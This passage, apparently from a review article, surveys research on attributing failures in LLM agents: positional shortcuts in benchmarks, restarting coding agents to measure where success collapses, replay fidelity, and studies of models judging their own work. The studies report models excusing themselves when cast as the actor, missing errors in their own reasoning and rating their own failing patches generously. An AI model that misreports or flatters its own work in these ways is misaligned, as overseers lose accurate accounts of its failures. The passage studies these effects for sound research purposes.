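| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% and 99.7% | 64.0% and 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100.0% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |

The fine-tuned models had clearly learned to use where the reasoning ended as a clue. GPT-4.1's and Claude Sonnet 5's scores fell much less, and none of their 361 correct answers moved to the new last step that had reasoning. Their scores on the original runs therefore depended little on this clue.

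A diagnostic model trained on injected errors may score almost perfectly on the benchmark and then fail on ordinary runs. Jin and colleagues split the text runs of Who&When Pro so that no task appears in both the training and test sets. This is good practice, but it doesn't remove clues that occur across tasks. Xu and Gao split their tasks the same way, and their classifier still found nearly every error.

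Rules that use only a step's position also do well on much of this benchmark. Choosing the last or second-to-last step, depending on the system, is right in 51% of all 6,257 text runs. The three judges that Jin and colleagues tested scored 60% to 64% when they read step by step, only about ten points better than the rule, and did much worse than the rule when they read the whole log at once. On the video runs of one agent, GPT-4.1 named the last step in 744 of 748 cases, almost exactly as the last-step rule would.

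Xu and Gao found different problems in two other benchmarks. In AFTraj, which mixes injected and natural failures, a classifier that reads one step at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 82 correct answers out of 163. The classifier found more of the injected errors (66% against 48%) but far fewer of the natural ones (20% against 55%), so the tie depends on the proportion of each in the benchmark.

Aegis tests how well models identify which agents in a team were at fault. Its main score combines precision and recall, and blaming every agent scores 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of the conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming everyone.

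### When position is useful information

One could object that a developer should use these patterns. If an agent nearly always fails by handing customers over too soon, opening each failed run at the last step will save time. A judge that ignores the pattern also wastes information, since a good estimate accounts for how often each kind of failure occurs.

This argument is reasonable when the pattern comes from the agent's own behaviour and persists. However, on the same airline tasks, the last-step rule was right 88% of the time for one model and 15% for another. A self-improving agent can also change the pattern through its own edits. If it stops handing customers over too soon, its remaining failures will have other causes, and the old rule may pick the wrong step. The traces of injected errors don't help in deployment, because ordinary failures don't contain them.

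Even a reliable positional rule doesn't explain why a run failed. One agent may transfer a customer because it misread the refund policy, and another because it had no tool for issuing refunds. The last-step rule gives the same answer for both, but the first agent needs a clearer policy and the second needs a new tool.

A pattern may also come from the design of the test, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found in a benchmark of attacks on agents. The malicious content arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of successful attacks, but this doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the tasks delivered it that way. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it targeted, they found no clear difference between service responses and local files.

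They would accept a method that estimates causes without replaying every run if someone has validated it on a representative set of failures with verified causes. A positional rule could in principle pass such a test, but it did no better than guessing on the 38 verified failures from the customer-service agents.

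## Restarting a coding agent from every step to find where it failed

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent from many points in its failed runs and counted how often it went on to succeed. They define the decisive step as the one where the agent's chance of success falls the most. Studies of failure attribution usually compare a judge's answer with a label that someone chose by reading the log, instead of using a measurement like this.

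Four OpenAI judges named this step in only 7 of 188 answers. At 66% of the steps they did name, the measured chance of success did not fall. These results are good evidence that the step a judge names is a poor guide to when the agent lost the task, but weaker evidence that judges can't recognise mistakes, because a real mistake does not always lower the agent's chances.

### The chance of success after each step

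The history hₜ consists of the task and everything the agent has done and observed in the first t steps. The prefix value V(hₜ) is the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from hₜ with the steps left in its budget. V(h₀) is therefore the agent's usual success rate on the task, and the value at the end of a failed run is 0. The drop at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

Suppose the agent normally fixes the date-parsing bug 60% of the time. The table shows two invented failures of five steps each, with drops in success rate given in percentage points.

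| After step | First run: chance | First run: drop | Second run: chance | Second run: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 60% | – | 60% | – |
| 1 | 70% | −10 | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 10% | 60 | 40% | 10 |
| 3 | 10% | 0 | 25% | 15 |
| 4 | 5% | 5 | 10% | 15 |
| 5 | 0% | 5 | 0% | 10 |

In the first run, the agent opens the right file at step 1, which improves its chances. At step 2 it decides that the bug is in the time-zone code, and its chance of success falls from 70% to 10%. It then edits that code, writes a script that passes and submits the result. The agent was already very likely to fail before it made the edit or wrote the weak script, though someone reading the log might blame either one.

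The drops in each run add up to 60 points. In the sum (V(h₀) − V(h₁)) + (V(h₁) − V(h₂)) + … + (V(h₄) − V(h₅)), every value except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, which leaves V(h₀) − V(h₅), or 60% − 0%. Each drop can therefore serve as that step's share of the blame, and a step that helps has a negative share.

Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if a single step accounts for at least half of the loss, and an erosion otherwise. The first run is a cliff, since one step accounts for 60 of the 70 points lost. In the second run, which is an erosion, the largest drop is only 15 points and two steps tie for it, so it makes little sense to look for a single decisive step.

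The point of no return is the earliest point from which the chance of success stays at or below 15%. The first run reaches it after step 2 and the second after step 4. In a real run the chance can only be estimated, so Shen and colleagues require a 95% upper confidence limit of no more than 15%. With 24 continuations, this requirement is met only if none of them succeeds.

### Measuring 47 failed runs

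The experiment used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, with a limit of 100 steps per run. The agent attempted each task eight times and succeeded in 68% of the runs. It solved 77 of the tasks every time and 28 of them never. Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the 21 tasks with two to six successes. When the agent almost never solves a task, its chance of success is already too low for a mistake to reduce it much, and failures on tasks it almost always solves are rare accidents.

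To restore a point in a run, the researchers re-executed the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software environment. After each command, they checked that its output and the changed files matched the original record. Of 94 runs, they discarded 24 that didn't match, often because a command printed a random value. The remaining runs included 47 failed ones, from 18 tasks.

The agent then continued from the restored point with its original conversation and no hint that anything had gone wrong. Shen and colleagues first ran eight continuations from points five or ten steps apart, then narrowed down the largest drops and ran more from the steps on either side. They also ran at least 16 continuations from just before and just after the steps the judges had named. In total, they ran 15,576 continuations, an average of 331 per failed run.

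The four judges were GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3. Each read the 47 failed runs and ten successful ones, and either named the first mistake or answered that there was none. The prompt did not reveal which runs had failed. Claude Opus 5.5 and a person with a software-engineering background separately labelled 30 of the failed runs and the same ten successful ones.

### What the judges missed

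Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosions. The decisive step usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 runs, it came no later than the agent's first change to the code. At the decisive step, the agent was usually just reading something. Only 6% of decisive steps were code changes, but the judges put 31% of their labels on code changes.

In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent confirmed the bug, then ran a search at step 6 because it had decided the fault lay in a different class. The search itself was harmless, but successful continuations fell from 9 of 32 before it to 0 of 32 after it. Three judges blamed step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth, o3, blamed step 49, a test run that passed.

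The table gives the results for each judge and for the two additional annotators.

| Annotator | Named the decisive step | No measured drop at the named step | Answered "no mistake" on a failed run | Found a mistake in a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 of 47 | 30 of 46 | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 47 | 30 of 46 | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 47 | 21 of 36 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 |
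| o3 | 0 of 47 | 26 of 34 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 of 30 | 9 of 12 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Human | 2 of 30 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 30 | 1 of 10 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and the human rarely found fault with a successful run, but they were hardly better at naming the decisive step. Caution about calling something a mistake therefore seems to be a different skill from finding where a task failed. Their figures for missed drops cover few steps, because Shen and colleagues ran continuations only around steps that the judges had also named.

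The seven correct answers are close to the number expected by chance. In 13 runs the researchers could only narrow the decisive step to a short interval, and they counted any answer inside it as correct. Given the published run lengths and intervals, a random guess would be right about 2.6% of the time, or about five times in 188. The seven correct answers also come from only three runs. The two GPT-6 judges gave identical answers on 52 of the 57 runs they read, so they are hardly independent.

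The newer judges were better at finding the right part of the run. Both GPT-6 judges came within three steps of the decisive step in 32% of the failed runs, compared with about 10% for a random guess, 11% for GPT-5.5 and 4% for o3. Shen and colleagues also found that 16% of the total loss occurred within one step of the GPT-6 judges' answers, compared with 4% for a random step. These judges therefore get some information about the cause from the log, though much less than a developer would want.

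### Restarting at the measured point or at a judge's label

A label could still be useful if it showed when to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues compared several rules for restarting. Their measured restart point is the earliest step at which a fresh run, limited to the remaining steps, is at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. The next table gives the expected success rate under each rule, first for failed runs and then for all runs of the same tasks.

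| When to restart | Failed runs only | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 44% |
| At the measured restart point | 29% | 57% |
| At the decisive step | 26% | 56% |
| At the point of no return | 20% | 53% |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 32% | 40% |
| At GPT-6 Astra's label | 32% | 37% |
| At GPT-5.5's label | 16% | 36% |
| At o3's label | 12% | 41% |
| Always after step 10 | 37% | 37% |

Over all runs, restarting from the measured point raises the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting from the step that any judge labels lowers it by three to eight points. On failed runs alone, the GPT-6 labels do slightly better than the measured point. They do worse overall because the GPT-6 judges also flag most of the successful runs, and restarting a successful run can make it fail.

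The comparison favors the measured rules. Shen and colleagues measured chances only in failed runs, so they assumed that these rules never restart a successful run, but they penalized the judges for every successful run flagged. Under the same assumption, the GPT-6 labels would do about as well as the measured point. An agent that already knows its run failed, for example from a failing test, would not risk restarting a successful one.

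The judges' 32% recovery rate is also weak evidence of skill at diagnosis, because restarting every failed run after step 10 recovers 37% with no diagnosis at all. On these tasks, leaving enough steps for another full attempt matters more than restarting at exactly the right step. GPT-5.5 and o3 did worse because they blamed later steps, on average steps 39 and 44, when too little of the budget remained.

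Shen and colleagues also carried out 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs that had a measured restart point. The agent succeeded in 39% of them, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. In 13 of the 30 runs, however, the restart point was step 0. Continuing and restarting are the same thing before the agent has done anything, so any difference there must be noise. The published results for individual runs bear this out:

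- In the 13 runs with a restart point at step 0, 26% of the restarts succeeded, compared with an estimated 27% for continuing.
- In the other 17 runs, 49% succeeded, compared with an estimated 25% for continuing.

Once the agent has started, the measured points are more useful than the overall figures suggest. The true advantage is probably a little smaller than 24 points, because the researchers picked steps with a low estimated chance of continuing, and some of those estimates will have been low by luck.

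In the most striking case, a run on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the agent's estimated chance of success was zero after step 19, but seven of eight fresh starts succeeded. None of the four judges had found a mistake in the failed run.

None of this gives an agent a practical rule for restarting, because finding the measured point takes hundreds of continuations. Running the task again a few times would take far less compute.

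### A mistake is not the same as a drop

The judges had to find the earliest error, whereas the curves show which error did the most damage. The judges' prompt, taken from an earlier benchmark called Traverse, defines an error as a "state-changing Thought or Action" that is wrong given the evidence available at the time. In the second run of the five-step example, a judge could reasonably name step 1, although steps 3 and 4 did more damage.

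A real mistake may also produce little or no drop in the chance of success. If the agent usually notices and corrects a certain error, its chances barely change when it makes one. The drop can also be small when the agent nearly always makes the error. Suppose it chooses the wrong function 90% of the time and then always fails, but otherwise always succeeds. Its chance of success before the choice is 10%, so the mistake lowers it by only 10 points, even though it explains every failure. Prefix values compare each action with what the same agent would usually do, so they are poor at revealing habitual mistakes, which may be the most valuable ones for a self-improving agent to fix.

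A sensible action can also be decisive. The search in the Matplotlib run was reasonable, but it led the agent away from the solution. A judge who asks whether the action was wrong given the evidence may be right not to flag it.

These differences explain some of the disagreement, but the labels still aren't useful for finding causes. The prompt also requires that the error "directly contributes to a wrong outcome", and developers usually want a label to help them prevent the failure. For most of the labelled steps, the agent's chance of success was about the same before and after the step.

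The measurements are also noisy. Shen and colleagues ran 32 or more continuations on both sides of the decisive drop in only 13 of the 47 runs. When they simulated their procedure on the fitted curves, it recovered the same decisive step only 28% of the time, or 47% if an answer within three steps counts. A judge that knew the true decisive step would therefore often have been marked wrong, so 7 of 188 is a poor measure of how far judges fall short.

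The finding about missing drops is more reliable because it does not depend on choosing a decisive step. It is still imprecise for any one label. With 16 continuations on each side, a real drop from 40% to 30% would be missed about a third of the time, and noise can also create a drop where there is none. But large drops should usually have been visible, and only 9 of the 162 labels had a measured drop of 20 percentage points or more.

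The 47 runs came from only 18 tasks, so the results might also depend on a few unusual bugs. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, which gave 60 failed runs from 33 tasks. The judges named the decisive step in 14 of 240 answers, and at 63% of the labelled steps the measured chance of success did not fall. Both GPT-6 judges found mistakes in all ten successful runs. The restart results were weaker, with a gain of five points at the measured point.

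The second agent was slow as well as weak, and 58% of its continuations ran out of steps. A drop late in one of its runs may mean only that too few steps remained. The problem was milder for the first agent, which ran out of steps in 31% of its continuations. In ten of the first agent's runs, the researchers allowed the full 100 steps after each restart, and the decisive step moved later in four of them.

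Some failures may have no identifiable decisive step. *Before the Fall* describes a similar method for agents that manage calendars, orders, email and inventory. The method looks for a point in the run from which failure is more likely than it was at the start. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had such a point partway through, five were failures from the outset and seven gave unstable results on replay.

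This evidence about self-attribution is again indirect, because the judges were not the agents that acted and came from a different developer. The experiment therefore does not show whether the Qwen agents could have identified their own decisive steps.

### When a restored run is not the same run

Restarting an agent gives a valid answer only if the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to measure and report how accurately they restored the state. In their snapshot experiment, restored copies agreed with one another but often differed from the live run because the snapshots did not include the random number generator's position.

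Every copy restarted the stream of random numbers from the beginning, but the live run had already used some of them by the time of the snapshot. The copies therefore had the same tool failures as one another but not as the live run. They differed from it about as often as copies with unrelated random numbers would have.

The common check of restoring several copies and seeing whether they match would have missed the error every time. The error appears only when someone compares a copy with the live run, or with a second run that re-executes the recorded commands from the start. Re-execution with the same random seed matched the live run in every state.

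Shen and colleagues re-executed commands and compared each step with the original record, so this warning applies less to their results. Their check could still miss something hidden at the restored point that matters only later. They also compared the success rate of restarted runs with that of ordinary runs, but only for restarts from the beginning. With eight restarts for each of five runs, this comparison could detect only a large error.

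Pakhomov and Nijkamp found another hidden problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. They restored the database files, but the software kept using copies it held in memory and gave no error message. A test that changed the files and checked the result exposed the fault.

It is less clear how often such errors change a conclusion. The snapshot experiment can't settle this because its fixed policy only retried failed tools, while a language model might have changed its plan. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* examined archived AppWorld failures and found a gap of 26 cases under strict checks of the reconstructed runs. Only four discrepancies remained in the final databases and test results, and one other case was not measured.

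*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replay to train coding agents, deliberately introduced errors by replacing the output of 5% or 10% of replayed steps with output from another rerun. The trained agent's performance declined gradually, and averaging two reruns instead of one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Random replay errors may therefore mostly add noise, which more runs can reduce, but more runs can't correct an error that always shifts the outcome in the same direction, such as a record missing from a restored database.

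Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on someone else's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent requests to one such model with the same random seed, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 responses matched. With a hosted model, researchers can instead check whether restored and original runs succeed equally often. That check is enough for estimating a prefix value, because a prefix value is itself a probability, but it takes many runs.

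### Three other ways to rerun a failure

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a diagnosis by trying to repair the failed run. It mainly studies Magentic-One, the hand-built system from Who&When in which one agent directs the others. A model divides the failed run into separate attempts at the task, suggests what went wrong in each, and rewrites the directing agent's plan or one of its instructions. The system then runs three times with that change, starting from a saved point just before it.

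These repairs succeeded in 18% of reruns on tasks from Who&When, 28% on a set of easier tasks and 49% on mathematics problems with another system. Ma and colleagues accept a diagnosis if at least two of the three reruns succeed. They reject it if the agents carry out the new instruction in at least two reruns but make little progress. Between 29% and 67% of the tests on the first system were inconclusive, often because the agents did not or could not follow the instruction. One diagnosis required jumping to the bottom of a web page, but the browsing agent had no tool for that.

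A successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis was right. Ma and colleagues don't report a placebo control, so some of the repaired runs might have succeeded anyway. In the Matplotlib run, for example, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 without help. A badly written instruction can also fail even when it targets the right step.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REFLECT*, go further by using the result of the rerun to revise the diagnosis. Their method picks a suspect step, adds a message that corrects the supposed error, and reruns the agent from there. If the rerun succeeds, the method compares the two runs to refine its final diagnosis. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model for diagnosis. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the study includes placebo messages and corrections at the wrong step as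 controls, but does not explain how it restores the earlier state or measure how accurately it does so.

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, normally keeps the steps before the suspect one and has the same model choose again and continue from there many times, without adding a correction. This measures the same thing as a prefix value, because choosing again at step 6 means continuing from the end of step 5. The method can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation or switch to another model.

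The two methods can still select different steps. Shah selects the latest step at which choosing again makes a statistically clear difference, while Shen and colleagues select the step with the largest drop in the chance of success. In the first run of the five-step example, the largest drop is at step 2. With 20 reruns per step, Shah's rule would probably also select step 2, since the later chances of 10% and 5% are hard to distinguish from zero. With thousands of reruns, it would select step 5, because choosing again there succeeds in one run in 20. Shah has validated the method only on artificial causal models with known answers, and the demonstrations use simulated tools.

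Rerunning the agent without help shows where its own choices make the difference between success and failure, but tends to miss mistakes it makes every time. Adding a correction can expose those mistakes because it gives the agent advice it would not have thought of. But good advice can also rescue a run from a step where the agent did nothing wrong, so the developer needs a control run with equally useful advice given at a different step.

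## Judging one's own failure and judging another agent's

A self-improving agent diagnoses its own failures, but most of the judges described so far read another system's record. Their scores are a good guide to self-attribution only if it matters little whose actions a model judges. Several experiments from 2026 show that presentation affects these judgments. Models blame an agent less when the prompt identifies them as that agent, and they point out an error less often when it appears in their own reasoning. It is less clear that they are worse at tracing failures they really caused. None of these studies compares how accurately a model finds the decisive step in its own failed runs and in another model's.

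### Blame that depends on the assigned role

Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed in the early 1970s that people tend to explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character, a pattern psychologists call the actor-observer asymmetry. For example, late drivers blame the traffic, while others call them lazy. Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies found almost no such difference on average, although it did appear for negative events.

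Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, looked for the same pattern in language models. Their Ambiguous Failure Benchmark has 200 short records of failures. Half involve a human user and an agent, and half involve two agents. GPT-5.1 invented the records under instructions to leave the cause open. In one, an agent asks another to clean up some code, and the second agent deletes 12 lines that look unused. The request may have been too vague, or the second agent may have been wrong not to ask what the request meant.

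Each model judged every record twice. One prompt told the model that it had carried out the actions, and the other that it was reviewing another agent's work. Each time, it had to blame either the agent or outside circumstances, such as vague instructions. The table counts the records on which its two answers differed, out of 100 of each kind. "Lenient as actor" means that the model blamed circumstances as the actor and the agent as the observer. "Harsh as actor" means the reverse.

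| Model | Human and agent: lenient as actor | Human and agent: harsh as actor | Two agents: lenient as actor | Two agents: harsh as actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

In all 12 comparisons, changes toward leniency as the actor outnumbered changes toward harshness. Inconsistency alone would produce about equal numbers of each, and only GPT-5.1's result of 5 lenient changes and 1 harsh one could easily be luck. The difference between the two counts equals the change in how often a model blames the agent. On the records with two agents, GPT-5.1 blamed the acting agent 65 times as an observer and 45 times as the actor.

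These records have no true answer, so the test measures inconsistency rather than error, and either the observer may be too harsh or the actor too lenient. The models also hadn't performed the actions, since only the prompt assigned them the role. The prompts changed the job as well as the author, and a reviewer is supposed to look for faults no matter who did the work. Asking the model to act as a reviewer of its own work would help separate these two effects.

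### Failures with a known cause

Li and colleagues also tested models on failures whose causes the researchers could check. A retrieval program looked up material for questions about financial reports or databases, and Qwen2.5-7B used that material to write code that produced an answer. The cause of a wrong answer was outside the answering agent's control if the program had missed something necessary, and was faulty reasoning if the agent had everything it needed. The tests also included correct answers, so a judge had three options.

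The next table shows how often several models chose the right option. The first row is calculated from the published number of cases of each kind, assuming the scores cover the whole evaluation set.

| Judge | Financial questions | Database questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common option | 42.1% | 65.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 43.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.8% | 47.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 53.1% | 33.8% |
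| Qwen3-4B | 51.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with a structured prompt | 57.6% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-4B after training (ReTAS) | 71.2% | 61.4% |

ReTAS is a version of Qwen3-4B that Li and colleagues trained to give the same diagnosis whether it takes the role of the agent or the reviewer. Each training example contains the reaction expected of a defensive agent or a critical reviewer, a check of that reaction against the evidence, and then a conclusion. For each question, the conclusion has to be the same in both roles. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for naming the true cause, answering the question correctly and using the right format.

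The training raised accuracy by 20 points on the financial questions and 28 on the database questions. It also made the model less lenient towards itself. Li and colleagues asked for a diagnosis of each case in both roles. The untrained model was lenient only as the actor in 22.7% of financial cases and 22.2% of database cases, compared with 5.4% and 10.2% for ReTAS.

The gain on the database questions is less impressive when compared with the simple rule in the first row. About two-thirds of those answers were correct, so a judge that always says "correct" would score slightly higher than ReTAS. If the scores cover only the failures, a judge that always blames faulty reasoning would be right 77% of the time. ReTAS may therefore have partly learned how common each cause is. On the financial questions, ReTAS beats both rules, which score 42% and 64%. The version trained on those questions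 was also more consistent on the two-agent records in the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark, giving 11 lenient answers as the actor instead of 29, so it probably learned something general about giving the same answer in both roles.

Only some of the inconsistency was self-serving. GLM-4.6 changed its diagnosis with its role in 52.7% of the financial cases. In fewer than half of those (24.8% of all cases), it excused the agent when cast as the actor and blamed the agent when cast as an observer. The judges were again reading another model's work, and the prompt set their role.

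### The same error under different labels

A model's response to an error can also depend on where the error appears in the conversation. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written reasoning about a mathematics or logic problem. They let the model continue for two turns and kept only the problems on which it did not correct the statement. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and counted how often it explicitly identified the error.

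In the other conditions, the researchers added an exact copy of the statement before the audit and labelled the copy as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. The models identified the error more often when it also appeared under another source's label. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one label produced a significant increase, and these increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The table gives the results for five combinations, each with 30 problems.

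| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Copy as user message | Copy as tool output | Copy as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

Repeating the statement could itself be a hint, so Chen and colleagues also tried placing the copy inside the model's own reasoning. This raised Qwen's rate by only 7 points. Setting the copy apart with brackets, a prefix or an unlabelled tag raised it by 17 to 23 points, compared with 53 for the memory label, so both the separation and the label seem to matter. Just warning Qwen in the prompt that previous thoughts might contain errors did not help, and it identified the error in only 3% of cases.

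The effect was weaker in models that already caught most of the errors. The gains for gpt-oss-20B were not significant, and DeepSeek-R1 identified every error under every label in a smaller check. The wording of the audit also mattered. When Qwen was asked to point out any wrong value by name, the memory label's advantage fell from 53 points to 7.

The labels had little effect on final answers, because the models often worked out the correct value without mentioning the false one. An agent that does this may finish its task but leave no record of the mistake for later diagnosis. But in a separate test where the false statement appeared under only one label, the label strongly affected the answer. Qwen used the false statement in its final answer 83% of the time when the statement appeared in its own reasoning, and at most 3% of the time when it came from another source. One instruction to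 treat the memory as true raised the 3% to 70%.

The results do not show how often models overlook mistakes they make themselves, because the researchers inserted the errors and selected problems on which the model had missed them. An earlier benchmark, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), suggests that the two rates can be very different. It reports a "blind spot" of 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning, based on inserted errors that the models corrected when the errors were attributed to a user but not when they were attributed to the models themselves. For the models' own errors, it could establish only that the models had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

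Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this kind of experiment a provenance swap. They propose running it on agents restored to an earlier point in a task, which would show whether the effect extends beyond single statements in mathematics and logic.

### When distance looks like self-interest

Agents can also appear to excuse themselves when they are not doing so. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain of six agents that handle successive steps, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods in a shop. The steps belonged to one, three or six companies. An error, such as a missing document or a quantity that contradicted earlier records, entered at one of the first five steps. Any agent that noticed a problem could report it and name the step where it thought the error had started.

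The agents seemed far worse at tracing errors to their own company.

| Agents' model | Number of companies | Correct when the error began in the agent's own company | Correct when it began in another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 18.5% | 63.8% |

But an agent's own company is also the one closest to it. With six companies, an error in the agent's own company entered at the agent's own step. The agent finds the error in the material it is handling and wrongly assumes that it came from an earlier step. An agent further down the chain would be correct to assume the same about that error, and it does.

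A habit of blaming one particular step can produce a similar gap, making agents look biased towards their own companies even if they ignore ownership. When a document was missing, GPT-4.1 mini blamed step 1 in 95% of cases. Suppose that there are six companies, that agents always blame step 1, that the error is equally likely to enter at each of the first five steps, and that every agent from that step onwards reports it. Agents reporting an error from their own step are then right 20% of the time. Across the five possible errors, agents further down file 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 reports. Only the five reports of an error that entered at step 1 are right, or 33%.

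Arslan checked this explanation with chains that belonged to a single company, where no agent had another company to blame. Accuracy one step away from the error still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the error had entered. With distance and position held fixed, ownership had almost no effect on accuracy. Accuracy with one company and with three was 97.7% and 97.6% at one position, 16.4% and 17.3% at another, and 5.4% and 1.6% at a third.

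The same confound could affect any comparison between how an agent judges its own failures and how it judges another agent's. An agent may judge its own failures less accurately because they happened closer to it or were harder to diagnose, so a fair comparison would need failures that are equally close and equally hard to diagnose.

Arslan also found that an outside judge may repeat the agents' mistakes if it reads their explanations. An auditor model read the agents' reports and named the step where the error had started. When no GPT-4.1 mini agent had suggested the right step, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing among five steps. Deleting the single clause that named the suspected step raised this to 45.2%. Stronger auditors had the same weakness. With the clause removed, GPT-5 improved from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 13.5% to 52.5%.

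When at least one agent had suggested the true step, deleting the agents' suggestions lowered the original auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. On these figures, hiding the suggestions helps if they are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. In a second simulation, of a software delivery process, hiding correct suggestions did no clear harm. A developer who wants a second opinion on a failure should probably withhold the agent's own diagnosis unless its past diagnoses have been reliable.

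### Models that review their own work

The experiments with roles and labels do not show what happens when a model has really done the work. *Self-Attribution Bias* tested this by having GPT-5 write patches for software bugs and rate how likely each was to be correct. The projects' tests showed which patches worked. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one, where 0.5 is chance.

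GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 when it saw them in a new session, 0.92 when it rated them in the turn after writing them, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated them in the same response. The AUROC fell mainly because GPT-5 rated failing patches more generously. Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches, even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. In a related test on insecure patches, explicitly stating who had written the code usually changed the average rating by no more than half a point out of ten. The effects were therefore largest when a model rated its own work in the same conversation where it had produced it.

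Having a model review its work in a new session may not always help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the model that had written the material scored 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a new one, which was not a significant difference. One reason may be that the errors were planted, so the model had no mistakes of its own to defend. The study is also weak evidence. Song excluded one set of original-session reviews because it could not be confirmed as unedited model output, and the remaining same-model records lack raw output.

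One new-session review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models.

Even in a new session, models can be poor judges of difficult work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had new agents review patches the same model had written for 100 larger programming tasks. The reviewers could read the code but not run the tests.

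| Model | Average predicted chance of success | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The reviewers could barely tell successful patches from failed ones. Every model was overconfident about other models' patches as well as its own, so favouritism doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Some of this preference was justified, because GPT's patches succeeded 8 to 13 points more often than the others. When asked to look for bugs, the reviewers rated 45% of failing patches at least 70% likely to succeed, down from 72%.

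A model reading a saved record may not recognise it as its own. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models identified their own code with 49% to 58% accuracy, after a correction for how readily they claimed authorship. Naming the author in the prompt is sometimes enough to change a model's verdict. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate collections of story ideas on a seven-point scale. The models gave an average of 4.9 to collections labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 to those labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection. The effect may be larger than in the code experiment because story ideas offer no objective test of quality. Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own selections once Chae and colleagues accounted for the selections' quality and the judges'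 severity.

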